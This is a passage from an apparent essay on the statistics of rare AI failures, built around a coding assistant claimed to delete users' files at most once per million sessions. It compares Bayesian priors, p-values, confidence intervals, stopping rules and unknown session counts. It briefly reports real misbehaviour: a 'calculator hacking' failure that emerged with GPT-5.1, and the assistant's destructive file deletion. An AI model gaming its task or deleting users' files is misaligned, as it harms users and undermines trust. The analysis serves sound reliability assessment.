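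The more serious gap is that both methods estimate the failure rate for given prompts, and users write their own. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the harmful requests without trying to trick the tested model, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. One estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. To address this, they estimate the risk for many requests and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the worst risk among unseen ones. This worked when the tested and unseen requests came from the same pool of paraphrases.

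Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define a distribution over prompts. Their method only needs to be able to query the model, takes as few as 200 evaluations, and works on commercial systems such as GPT-5.4. But they generate the prompts from random numbers with the help of a second model, so the prompts don't come from a real population of users, and they tell readers to treat the results "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* demonstrates its techniques on a small model trained on children's stories, where the rare event is a story that is unusually hard to read.

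Deployment simulation has a realistic mix of prompts but too few samples to find a one-in-a-million failure. Rare-event estimators can estimate much lower probabilities, but on prompts that may not resemble real use. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but they leave this to future work. Until someone uses this method to test the claimed rate, a developer's tight prior at one in a million depends mostly on judgement.

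### The worst prior consistent with partial beliefs

An assessor who can't defend a complete prior may still be able to defend a few statements about it, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* develops a version in which the assessor gives the probability that the rate lies in each of several ranges. Among the many priors that fit these probabilities, the method finds the one that, given the test results, gives the software the lowest chance of getting through its next m uses without failing. This worst prior puts all the probability of each range on a single rate. It shows how bad the system could be without contradicting the assessor's statements, not what the assessor believes.

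Suppose the customer in the running example says only that she is 90% confident in the claim. The prior least favorable to the claim puts that 90% on a rate of exactly zero, which also counts as "at most one in a million". One deletion rules out a rate of zero, so her confidence drops from 90% to 0%. The most favorable prior puts the 90% on a rate of exactly one in a million and the other 10% on a rate so high that seeing only one deletion in 10,000 sessions would be practically impossible, so her confidence rises to nearly 100%. Both priors are consistent with what she said. The earlier answer of 19% came from placing the 90% on one particular rate and the 10% on another.

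Being cautious about the prior can require much more testing. The paper considers a requirement that the software have about a 99% chance of completing its next 46 uses without a failure. An assessor who adopts a uniform prior, on which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, needs 4,602 uses without a failure. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, needs 46,861 in the worst case. If one failure has been observed, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

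If the assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges and a single failure occurs, the guaranteed chance of future success is zero, however many successes are observed. The worst prior puts all of the lower range's probability at a rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and all of the upper range's at a rate close to 1. Adding a third range helps, but the guarantee still can't exceed the chance of surviving m uses at the top rate of the middle range. If that rate is one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 46 uses is capped at 95.5%, so a 99% requirement can't be met once a failure has occurred. If it is one in 10,000, the cap is 99.5% and the requirement can be met.

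The paper argues that a guarantee of zero, though it may seem absurd for software that has nearly always worked, shows which unfavourable conclusions the assessor's evidence has failed to exclude. It adds that avoiding this result takes strong evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. This is right, but it limits the method's use for a claim like one in a million. The paper acknowledges that at extreme reliability levels the partial beliefs must themselves be strong enough to influence the result heavily, so the assessor must again defend a prior.

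### Repair after a failure

Littlewood and Wright's advice to keep the full record after a repair came out of discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software could fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, the occasions on which it must act. If it failed during testing, the regulator would insist on a repair, and the obvious policy was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test.

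Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has about a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands. If the tester restarts the test after every failure, the software will eventually pass even if no repair works.

If the next test counts all earlier demands as well as the failure, its length depends on when the failure occurred. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and one failure raises the required total to 6,635, whenever it occurs. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it must complete 5,635 more without failure, a longer test than the original. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033 more. Littlewood and Wright were unhappy with the second result, because software that had just failed a test would face an easier one.

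They traced the problem to the form of the requirement. Being 99% confident that a rate is below some limit says nothing about how bad the rate might be in the remaining 1% of cases. They preferred to ask for the probability that the system will get through a stated amount of future use. For the Gamma model with a uniform prior, after k failures in n trials, that probability for the next m trials is

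(n / (n + m))^(k + 1)

For the coding assistant, about 4.6 million sessions without a deletion give 99% confidence in the claim, but only an 82% chance that the next million sessions will be free of deletions. One deletion in those 4.6 million sessions squares that chance, reducing it to about 67%. Restoring it to 82% takes a total of about 9.7 million sessions. Even if the deletion came at the end of the first test, the repaired assistant would need another 5.1 million clean sessions, more than the original test required. Littlewood and Wright prove that a failure always lengthens the next test under this form of requirement.

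The paper argues that repairing a fault may not lower the failure rate much, because nobody knows how much of the rate came from that fault. Evidence on ordinary software suggests that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be tiny. A repair can also introduce a new and worse fault, which the paper acknowledges its model doesn't cover. AI systems carry this risk too. Calculator hacking, the misbehaviour behind OpenAI's worst forecast, first appeared when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5. If the fix to the coding assistant involves retraining the model, the earlier sessions are weaker evidence about the new version, and the count doesn't show whether the failure rate rose or fell.

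### The objection that the prior decides the result

Critics of Bayesian methods will object that a developer can get whatever answer it wants from the calculations in this section. For a single failure, they are largely right. The same deletion in 10,000 sessions multiplies the estimated rate by 10 or by 1.1, depending on the value of a the developer chose. The failure adds 1 to a, which makes little difference if a was already 10.

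Littlewood and Wright answer the general form of the objection by pointing out that their uniform prior gives almost exactly the same results as classical statistics, which uses no prior. The classical requirement is 4,603 clean demands where theirs is 4,602, and 6,636 where theirs is 6,635. Someone who distrusts priors can therefore treat the uniform one as an approximation to the classical method. This works for a reactor system that must fail at most once in 1,000 demands, but it is less reassuring for a claimed failure rate of one in a million. Before any testing, a uniform prior gives that claim a probability of only one in a million and puts the expected share of sessions in which the assistant deletes files at one half. That is implausible, and Littlewood and Wright say that a prior based on real information is better when one is available.

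A stronger reply is that the prior shows exactly what people disagree about. The customers who started at 90% and 99% accept the same ratio of 37.2 and differ only about the evidence they had before the deletion, which they can examine. A developer can publish its expected rate and its a and b before release, and outsiders can later check them against the outcome, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If a developer's published forecasts are repeatedly accurate to within a factor of 1.5, a tight prior is justified, at least for failures of similar frequency. If it first mentions a = 10 after a user has lost files, it is making the kind of after-the-fact adjustment that Popper wanted rules of method to exclude.

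## How p-values and confidence intervals read the same failure

Anyone who distrusts both the developer's prior and the sceptic's rival rate can analyse the deletion with a p-value or a confidence interval, which need neither. Unlike the likelihood ratio, these methods depend on outcomes that could have occurred but didn't.

A p-value is the probability, if the claim were true, of a result at least as unfavourable to it as the one observed. For one deletion, that means one deletion, two deletions and so on, which is every outcome except none. The probability of no deletion in n sessions is (1 − p0)^n, so

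p-value = 1 − (1 − p0)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n × p0)

When the p-value is small, it is almost the same as the expected number of failures under the claim. In 10,000 sessions the claim implies 0.01 deletions, and the p-value is 1.0%. By convention, testers reject a claim when the p-value is at most 5%. The p-value reaches 5% when n × p0 = 0.0513, so one deletion justifies rejecting the claim only if it came from fewer than about 51,300 sessions. This threshold applies to a critic who chose this assistant before the incident. Someone who searches many products for incidents will find small p-values by chance.

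A p-value above 5% doesn't support the claim. To support it, the developer has to reject the opposite hypothesis, that the rate is one in a million or higher. The results at least as unfavourable to that hypothesis are one deletion or none, which have probability e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), where λ is again n × p0. This probability falls below 5% when λ exceeds 4.74, which requires more than 4.74 million sessions. Between 51,300 and 4.74 million sessions, a single deletion therefore doesn't justify rejecting either hypothesis.

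### The exact interval for one failure

Clopper and Pearson introduced the standard interval for a proportion in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). They describe limits that, in repeated samples, contain the true proportion in a stated percentage of cases. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), theirs is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulators require an exact one.

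Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives the limits from p-values. The interval contains every rate that a test would not reject. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which one or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which one failure or none would have that probability. For a single failure in n trials, with n large, these are

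lower limit ≈ 0.0253 / n, upper limit ≈ 5.57 / n

The upper limit is 220 times the lower one, however many sessions there were.

| Sessions | p-value of the claim | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 395,000 | 1 in 1,790 |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 1 in 1,970,000 | 1 in 8,970 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,950,000 | 1 in 17,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 39,500,000 | 1 in 179,000 |

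With 50,000 sessions, the p-value is below 5%, yet the 95% interval contains the claimed rate, so a critic and the developer could each cite a correct calculation. The two results differ because the p-value counts only outcomes with more failures than the claim predicts, while the interval splits its 5% error equally between rates that are too low and too high. A one-sided 95% lower limit puts the whole 5% at the lower end. That limit is 0.0513/n, or 1 in 975,000, which just excludes the claimed rate. The one-sided upper limit is 4.74/n, or about 1 in 10,500.

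Scholz recommends one-sided upper limits when the rate is small and the purpose is to control a risk. The two-sided interval is very cautious for rare failures. If the claim is exactly true and developers each run 50,000 sessions, 99.9% of them will get an interval that contains the true rate, because the interval excludes that rate only when a developer sees two or more deletions.

Statisticians have proposed shorter intervals that cover the true rate about 95% of the time on average over all possible rates. Scholz rejects this criterion for bounding risks because good average coverage can hide poor coverage at particular rates. After one failure in n sessions, the score interval, one of these alternatives, runs from about 0.18/n to 5.7/n. A critic using it would reject the claim after one deletion in any number of sessions up to about 176,000. If the claim were true, the chance of at least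 one deletion in that many sessions would be 16%, so the critic would be wrong about three times as often as the 95% label implies.

### The rule of three

With no failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives almost exactly 3/n for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of operations, and credited it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, gives a higher limit of about 3.7/n because he allows 2.5% for error at the upper end, as in a two-sided interval. The other 2.5% has no effect because the lower limit is already zero.

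For the coding assistant, three million sessions without a deletion would put the upper limit at one in a million. A single deletion raises the limit from 3/n to 4.74/n, so reaching one in a million would take 4.74 million sessions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* discusses the guidance in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, for software already in use. Under that guidance, nearly 500,000 hours without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software averages at least 100,000 hours between failures, and one failure would void the conclusion. According to the chapter, the software and its operating conditions must not change during those hours, and the guidance is practically inapplicable in most cases.

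Drug companies also apply the rule of three to a side effect that appears only after a medicine has gone on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under regulatory guidance, they should estimate its frequency as 3 divided by the number of patients studied, rather than use the rate of spontaneous reports. The paper notes that this can make a side effect seem more common than it is. If the developer had tested 30,000 sessions without a deletion and a user then reported one, the rule would give a rate of up to 1 in 10,000. This matches the sceptic's figure, but the calculation would depend only on the size of the test.

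*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that upper 95% limits, which people use to be cautious, can backfire in later calculations. After one deletion in 50,000 sessions, someone who took the upper limit as the estimate would predict 95 deletions in the next million sessions, compared with 20 if they used the observed frequency. The paper advises analysts to be candid rather than conservative by putting what they know into a prior and using the whole posterior distribution. It acknowledges that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions about rare events.

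### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose the deletion came in the 40,000th session. A tester who had planned to run exactly 40,000 sessions would have the same log as one who had planned to stop at the first deletion.

Both testers get a p-value of 3.9% against the developer's claim. "At least one deletion in 40,000 sessions" and "the first deletion comes by session 40,000" are the same event, so it has the same probability under either plan.

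The upper limit on the failure rate depends on when the tester planned to stop. If the rate were the sceptic's one in 10,000, a tester who planned to run 40,000 sessions would see at most one deletion 9.2% of the time. A tester who planned to stop at the first deletion would get through 39,999 sessions without one only 1.8% of the time. At the 5% level, only the second tester would reject the sceptic's rate. In general, stopping at the first failure lowers the 95% upper limit after n sessions from 4.74/n to about 3/n, because the limit then depends on the run of clean sessions before the failure, so the rule of three applies. Scholz shows that the lower limit is the same under either plan.

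A Bayesian with a fixed prior reaches the same posterior under both plans, because the probabilities of the data differ only by the factor n, which cancels as it did in the likelihood ratio.

The likelihood principle is the general version of this result. Two sets of data carry the same evidence about a rate if their probabilities differ only by the same constant factor at every possible rate. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) presents the Bayesian case for trials with two possible outcomes. Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes the corresponding rule for stopping from a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage. Under that rule, if someone collects data until the data meet a criterion they are sure to meet eventually, the data have exactly the same import as if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

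The statisticians James Berger and Robert Wolpert offer a practical argument for the principle. If an experimenter dies without recording the stopping rule, nobody should have to guess it to analyse the results. Outsiders who learn of an AI failure are often in that position, because they don't know why the developer stopped counting trials when it did. A frequentist can reply that a Bayesian analysis has the same problem when nobody recorded the prior.

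The main frequentist objection is that a persistent experimenter can get a significant result by choosing when to stop. Suppose a critic tests the developer's claim after each deletion and publishes as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. One deletion is enough within about 51,300 sessions, two within 355,000 and three within 818,000. If the claim is exactly true, the critic has an 8.6% chance of rejecting it within 355,000 sessions and an 11% chance within 818,000, and is certain to reject it eventually.

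The developer can also overstate its confidence by extending its test. It plans to announce that the deletion rate is below one in a million if three million sessions pass without a deletion. If exactly one deletion occurs, it extends the test to 4.74 million sessions and makes the announcement if no more follow. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the developer makes this false announcement 7.6% of the time, although the 95% confidence it reports allows at most 5%.

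Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, agrees that an experimenter who keeps sampling until the result is significant cheats by quoting the significance level for a fixed sample, but he argues that a Bayesian needs no correction. If the hypothesis under test is false, the experimenter will usually stop early, and the hypothesis's posterior probability will fall. If it is true, reaching significance will usually take a large sample, where a barely significant result raises that probability.

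If the rival rate is chosen in advance, the 1/k limit on misleading likelihood ratios holds under any stopping rule. Suppose the critic stops as soon as the ratio against the claim reaches 20. The sequences of sessions that end this way are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities under the rival rate sum to at most 1. Each is at least 20 times less probable under the claimed rate, so those probabilities sum to at most 1/20. If the developer's claim is true, the critic therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching that ratio, however long the critic keeps watching.

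In *Sensitivity of Bayes Inference with Data-Dependent Stopping Rules*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1984) argue that Bayesians are formally correct to ignore the stopping rule, but that a wrong prior has worse consequences in repeated use when the data determine when to stop. So a Bayesian analysing an incident can leave the stopping rule out of the formula, but should test the conclusion against more than one prior.

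### One deletion in 50,000 sessions

With one deletion in 50,000 sessions, the p-value is 4.9%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the claimed failure rate. A Bayes factor also requires a rival hypothesis and, if that hypothesis covers a range of rates, a probability distribution over them.

Under the claim, the expected number of deletions is 0.05, and the probability of exactly one is 0.05 × e^(−0.05), or 4.76%. If the rival hypothesis is that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, every possible number of deletions from 0 to 50,000 has the same probability, 1/50,001. Dividing 4.76% by this gives a Bayes factor of about 2,400 in favour of the claim.

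Now suppose the rival spreads its probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from one in a million to one in 100. Each tenfold range, such as one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, then gets a quarter of the total. A density even in the logarithm is proportional to 1/p. Multiplying it by the probability of one deletion, n × p × e^(−n × p), cancels the p, and integrating gives

P(one deletion) = (e^(−n × 0.000001) − e^(−n × 0.01)) / ln(10,000)

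For 50,000 sessions, this is 0.951 / 9.21, or 10.3%. Dividing it by 4.76% gives a Bayes factor of 2.2 against the claim. The table adds other rival hypotheses for the same deletion.

| Rival hypothesis | Probability of exactly one deletion | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 exactly | 36.8% | 7.7 against the claim |
| 1 in 10,000 exactly | 3.4% | 1.4 for the claim |
| Log-uniform, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20.5% | 4.3 against |
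| Log-uniform, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 10.3% | 2.2 against |
| Log-uniform, 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 | 6.9% | 1.4 against |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 in 10,000 | 19.2% | 4.0 against |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.4 for |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 24 for |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.002% | 2,400 for |

The largest likelihood ratio against the claimed rate is 7.7, below the 8 that Royall called fairly strong evidence, even though the p-value is significant at the 5% level.

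The results for uniform rivals depend heavily on the highest rate included. Raising that rate from 1 in 10,000 to 100% changes the result from 4:1 against the claim to 2,400:1 in favour. The same change moves the log-uniform result only from 4.3:1 to 1.4:1, always against the claim. The range still matters for a log-uniform rival, but a rough range is easier to defend than a single figure.

The uniform rival on 0 to 1 is a poor choice because it puts most of its probability on failure rates that hardly anyone suspects. It puts 90% on rates above one in ten, at which 50,000 sessions would produce more than 5,000 deletions on average, and only 0.01% on rates below one in 10,000, which include every rate the critics have in mind. A factor of 2,400 therefore mainly shows that the assistant doesn't delete files in a large share of its sessions, and customers would already have noticed if it did.

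### The Lindley paradox

Statisticians call this kind of conflict the Lindley paradox. A significance test rejects an exact hypothesis, while a Bayesian who spreads the alternative's prior probability over a wide range of values finds that the same data support the hypothesis. According to Shafer (1982), Harold Jeffreys was the first to study the disagreement, in 1939, and Lindley was the first to call it a paradox.

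Lindley considered the average of n measurements that follow a bell curve. He put half the prior probability on one exact value for the true mean, spread the rest evenly over an interval around it, and supposed that the observed average was just significant at the 5% level. With 10 measurements, the posterior probability of the exact value falls from 50% to about 16%, so a Bayesian would also doubt it. With 300 measurements the posterior probability is 50%, and with 100,000 it is 95%. As the sample grows, a just-significant average lies closer to the exact value, and the spread-out half of the prior puts less probability in the shrinking region around it.

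The same happens with the assistant. One deletion in 50,000 sessions, two in 355,000 and three in 818,000 are each just significant at the 5% level. Yet the Bayes factors favour the claim by about 2,400, 16,000 and 33,000 over a rival hypothesis in which the failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Lindley traced the conflict to the difference between an area and a height. A p-value is the area under the probability curve at and beyond the observed result, so it includes results more extreme than any that occurred, while a Bayesian uses only the height of the curve at the observed result. This difference explains almost none of the conflict for a single rare failure, because under the claimed rate the chance of one or more deletions in 50,000 sessions is 4.88% and the chance of exactly one is 4.76%. The disagreement comes from the probability of the deletion under the rival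 hypothesis, which the p-value leaves out.

The paradox also requires a lump of prior probability on one exact value. Lindley defended this for cases where one value is special, such as a card-guessing test with five symbols, in which a subject without telepathic powers has a success rate of exactly one in five. He acknowledged that cases with no special value may be more common. A claimed failure rate of at most one in a million seems to be one of these, since exactly one in a million stands out only because the developer chose a round number.

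An assessor can avoid the lump by spreading belief over rates on both sides of the claim. Suppose the prior is log-uniform from one in 10 billion to one in 100. The claimed rate is in the middle on the logarithmic scale, so the prior probability that the claim is true is 50%. After one deletion in 50,000 sessions, the posterior probability is 4.9%, the same as the p-value. The two are equal for any number of sessions, n, if the range extends downwards without limit and its upper end is well above 1/n.

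The Bayes factor here is about 20 against the claim, well above the limit of 7.7. That limit applies to comparisons with the claimed rate itself, but this claim also includes rates thousands of times lower, which make any deletion much more surprising. A developer that says "at most one in a million" when it means "about one in a million" therefore makes its claim easier to discredit.

The choice of prior is still disputed. According to a Taylor & Francis statistics text, a typical example of the paradox relies on a "silly prior" for any realistic situation. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, reviews several proposed resolutions. Cousins (2017), in *The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and discovery criteria in high energy physics*, finds no consensus among statisticians on the correct resolution or on how much the paradox matters for scientific communication. For rare AI failures,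 at least, the choice between a uniform and a log-uniform rival is fairly easy, because a uniform prior on 0 to 1 conflicts with what everyone already knows about the product.

### Which question each method answers

A p-value of 4.9% means that, if the claim is exactly true, 4.9% of developers who each run 50,000 sessions would see at least one deletion. This helps a regulator who applies one rule to many developers limit how often it accuses an honest one. It is not the probability that the claim is true. With even prior odds, that probability is 4.9% under the wide log-uniform prior, 32% when the exact claim is compared with the log-uniform rival up to one in 100, and 99.96% when it is compared with the uniform rival on 0 to 1.

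The 95% in a confidence interval also describes the procedure. Clopper and Pearson's method guarantees that a stated share of its intervals will contain the true rate, but it doesn't give the probability that this one does. Costa argues that such a guarantee shows how often a rule succeeds over repeated use but not why we should believe its result in a single case. A customer deciding whether to give the assistant access to her files needs a posterior probability for this product's failure rate, which requires a prior. A regulator may reasonably prefer a method whose error rate doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

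The statistician D. R. Cox said in a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* that the Bayesian argument avoids depending on the sampling rule by answering a somewhat different question from the usual one. If so, the two testers with identical logs can both be right. The one who stopped at the first deletion followed a procedure with different long-run errors, but both logs give the same evidence about the assistant.

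Scholz also raises the problem that a confidence limit on a very small rate involves two risks, the failure rate itself and the chance that the limit is wrong. After three million sessions without a deletion, a developer can state with 95% confidence that the assistant deletes files at most once in a million sessions. The 5% chance that the method gives a wrong limit is 50,000 times the stated rate. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% would make the two equal, but it would take about 13.8 million sessions without a deletion. Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the two risks.

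## When nobody knows how many trials there were

Every calculation so far has used the number of sessions, which outsiders seldom know. Suppose a customer reads in the news that the coding assistant deleted someone's files, but neither the article nor the developer gives the number of sessions. Santoro describes a similar gap in hiring. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and more than 90% of employers with such software rely on it for first-cut decisions. But employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, and vendors don't report volumes, so outsiders can't count the decisions.

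The customer still knows something about N, though. If the assistant has been on sale for a year, she can be confident that people have run more than a hundred sessions and fewer than a trillion. She can turn this knowledge into a probability distribution on N and average the likelihood over it.

### Averaging over the possible counts

If N takes the value n with probability f(n), the probability of exactly one failure at rate p is

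P(one failure | p) = Σ f(n) × n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible counts. The likelihood ratio is this average at the rival rate divided by the same average at the claimed rate.

Suppose the customer is 95% sure that there were 10,000 sessions but allows a 5% chance that there were a million. At the claimed rate of one in a million, the probability of exactly one deletion is 0.99% in 10,000 sessions and 36.8% in a million. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.99% + 0.05 × 36.8%, or 2.8%. At the sceptic's rate of one in 10,000, the probabilities are 36.8% and practically zero, so the average is 35%. Exactly one deletion is therefore 12.6 times as likely at the sceptic's rate as at the claimed rate, compared with 37 times if she were certain that there were 10,000 sessions.

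Averaging the two likelihood ratios by their original weights instead would give about 35, which is wrong because the deletion changes how probable each session count is. If the claim is true, a deletion is 37 times as probable in a million sessions as in 10,000, so the 5% possibility accounts for two thirds of the 2.8%. A customer who still trusts the claim should therefore conclude that there were probably a million sessions.

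The averaged ratio is still a weighted average of the ratios for the separate counts, with weights that reflect this shift, so it can't fall outside their range. Someone who refuses to put probabilities on N can therefore still set limits on the ratio, but they are wide. If she says only that N lies between 1,000 and 100,000, the ratio could be anything from a factor of 91 against the claim to a factor of 200 in its favour.

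### The case in which one failure favours no rate

Now suppose that the customer doesn't know even the order of magnitude. One way to express this is to treat every tenfold range as equally plausible, so that a count between 1,000 and 10,000 is as likely as one between a million and ten million. The weight on each count n is then proportional to 1/n. Putting 1/n into the sum gives

Σ (1/n) × n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = p × Σ (1 − p)^(n − 1) = p × (1/p) = 1

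The n cancels, leaving a geometric series that adds up to 1/p. The result is 1 for every failure rate above zero. The likelihood ratio between any two such rates is therefore 1, so the report gives no information about which is right.

The result of 1 is a relative weight, not a probability, because the weights 1/n add up to infinity and can't be scaled to total 100%. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Any constant multiplying the weights would be the same for both rates here, so it cancels out of the ratio.

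The result holds because a single failure is evidence about the product of N and p. An assistant that deletes files once in 10,000 sessions should produce two deletions in 20,000 sessions, and one that deletes files once in a million sessions should produce two in two million. For every number of sessions that fits the sceptic's rate, a number 100 times larger fits the developer's rate equally well, and the 1/n weights make the two ranges equally plausible.

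More failures don't help, because the sum for k failures is 1/k whatever the rate. The customer could infer from ten reported deletions that N × p is probably near ten, but not whether the assistant fails often or just has many users. A single deletion rules out only a rate of exactly zero.

Ecologists have a version of this problem when they count animals without knowing how many there are or how likely they are to spot each one. Raftery (1987), in *Inference for the Binomial N Parameter*, proposed a solution that explains the result above more generally. He treated N as a draw from a Poisson distribution and put independent priors on the expected count and the chance of spotting an animal. His reason was that experienced wildlife officials may have a better idea of how many animals they will see on a given day than of how many live in the whole park. Whatever the two priors are, a single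 count then can't change belief about the chance of spotting an animal, because the probability of that count depends only on the expected count.

If a journalist expects about one story a month about deleted files from any popular assistant, however reliable, then a story gives her no evidence about that assistant's reliability. Her expectation is reasonable only if she thinks more reliable assistants get proportionately more use.

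Raftery also derived a probability distribution for N from a single count. His prior for someone with little knowledge combines the 1/N weights with a uniform prior on the rate. After a count of x, the probability of each possible N is x / (N × (N + 1)), and the median is 2x. Harold Jeffreys had obtained the same formula for the number of bus lines in a town, given the number on one bus. For one deletion, the formula gives an even chance that there was only one session. This is absurd for a commercial product, and it results from the uniform prior on the rate.

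### Putting limits on the count

The improper prior extends to counts larger than the number of sessions anyone could have run. Suppose the customer is sure that N lies between A and B and spreads her belief log-uniformly between them, with density 1 / (N × ln(B/A)). Multiplying this by the Poisson probability of one failure cancels the N again, and integrating from A to B gives

P(one failure | p) = (e^(−p × A) − e^(−p × B)) / ln(B/A)

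The table applies this to the claimed and rival rates, with A = 1,000.

| Largest plausible N (B) | Median N | Mean N | One deletion at the claimed rate | One deletion at the rival rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 3,900 | 0.39% | 23.3% | 60 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 21,500 | 2.0% | 19.6% | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 145,000 | 9.1% | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,090,000 | 10.8% | 9.8% | 0.91 |

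The customer who began 90% confident in the claim ends at 48% if she thinks N could be as high as 100,000, and at 86% if she thinks it could be as high as a million. With exactly 10,000 sessions, she ended at 19%.

The upper end of the range decides the result because one deletion is most likely at different counts under the two rates. In the million-session row, N is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold ranges. Under the claimed rate, 85% of the probability of one deletion comes from counts between 100,000 and a million. Almost none of it comes from there under the rival rate, which would produce at least ten deletions on average at those counts. Under the rival rate, 59% of the probability comes from counts between 1,000 and 10,000, where the claimed rate would hardly ever produce a deletion. Raising B from 10,000 to a million therefore adds the counts at which one deletion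 best fits the developer's claim.

For small N, the chance of a failure under the claim is close to N × p0, so the average chance is close to p0 times the mean of N. The mean can be far above the median. In the 100,000-session row, the customer's middle guess is 10,000 sessions, and at exactly 10,000 one deletion would have a probability of 1% under the claim. The averaged probability is about twice that because the mean is 21,500. Replacing a wide range with its middle value therefore makes the claim look worse than the evidence warrants.

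This mistake is easy to make because people often estimate usage by multiplying guesses, such as the number of customers, sessions per customer per week and weeks on sale. Errors in the guesses multiply too, so the result tends to have a long upper tail. For example, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 10,000 and a 90% range from 1,000 to 100,000 has a mean of about 27,000.

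The mean stops being a good guide once N × p0 approaches 1. Beyond a few million sessions, we would expect several deletions even if the developer is honest, so larger counts don't help explain why there was just one. The ratio therefore stays at about 0.91 as B goes from ten million to infinity.

### What the lower end can do

With A = 1,000, the incident count never noticeably favours the developer, whatever the upper limit. The customer can't rule out that there were only a few thousand sessions, and in that case the sceptic's rate explains a single deletion well enough. If N were known to be ten million, one deletion would be overwhelming evidence for the claim over the sceptic's rate.

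| Smallest plausible N (A) | Ratio if B = 100,000 | Ratio if B = 1,000,000 | Ratio if B = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.00008 | 0.00005 |

As B grows without limit, the ratio approaches e^(−A × (p1 − p0)), so the support for the claim is limited by the number of sessions that certainly took place. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 changes little, because both are well below the 10,000 sessions in which the sceptic expects one deletion. Raising it to 100,000 changes the ratio greatly. A developer with a good record that wants to keep its exact usage secret could still publish a minimum number of sessions.

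A critic of the claimed rate needs a maximum for the number of sessions, even if they distrust any distribution on N. Zhang compared hypotheses by their best-fitting rates, and one can extend the idea by also using the count that best fits each hypothesis. The claimed rate fits best with a million sessions and the sceptic's rate with 10,000. Each then gives one deletion a probability of 36.8%, so the ratio is 1. If the critic can show that there were at most 100,000 sessions, the claimed rate gives one deletion a probability of at most 9%, and the ratio becomes 4.1 in favour of the sceptic's rate. The smallest plausible count matters only if it exceeds 10,000.

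A second deletion also becomes informative once N has a ceiling. If N is between 1,000 and 100,000, the ratio against the claim is 9.6 after one deletion and 213 after two. With a ceiling of a million, the second deletion raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 3.8, and with a ceiling of ten million the ratio stays at about 1.

This assumes that the customer has the same distribution for N under both hypotheses, which may be wrong. An assistant that deletes files once in 10,000 sessions might lose its customers long before it reaches a million sessions. If the customer caps N at 100,000 for the sceptic's rate and at a million for the claimed rate, the ratio is 2.2 instead of 1.4. This helps the sceptic because the lower cap rules out session counts at which the sceptic's rate would make as few as one deletion very unlikely.

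### Why equal weight on every count isn't neutral

A uniform distribution, which makes every count up to an upper bound B equally likely, may seem the simplest choice. According to Raftery, the statisticians Draper and Guttman used it in 1971 to estimate how many appliances of some type were in a service area from the number brought in for repair each week. Raftery also reports that Kahn warned in 1987 that the result depends crucially on B, although Draper and Guttman had suggested otherwise.

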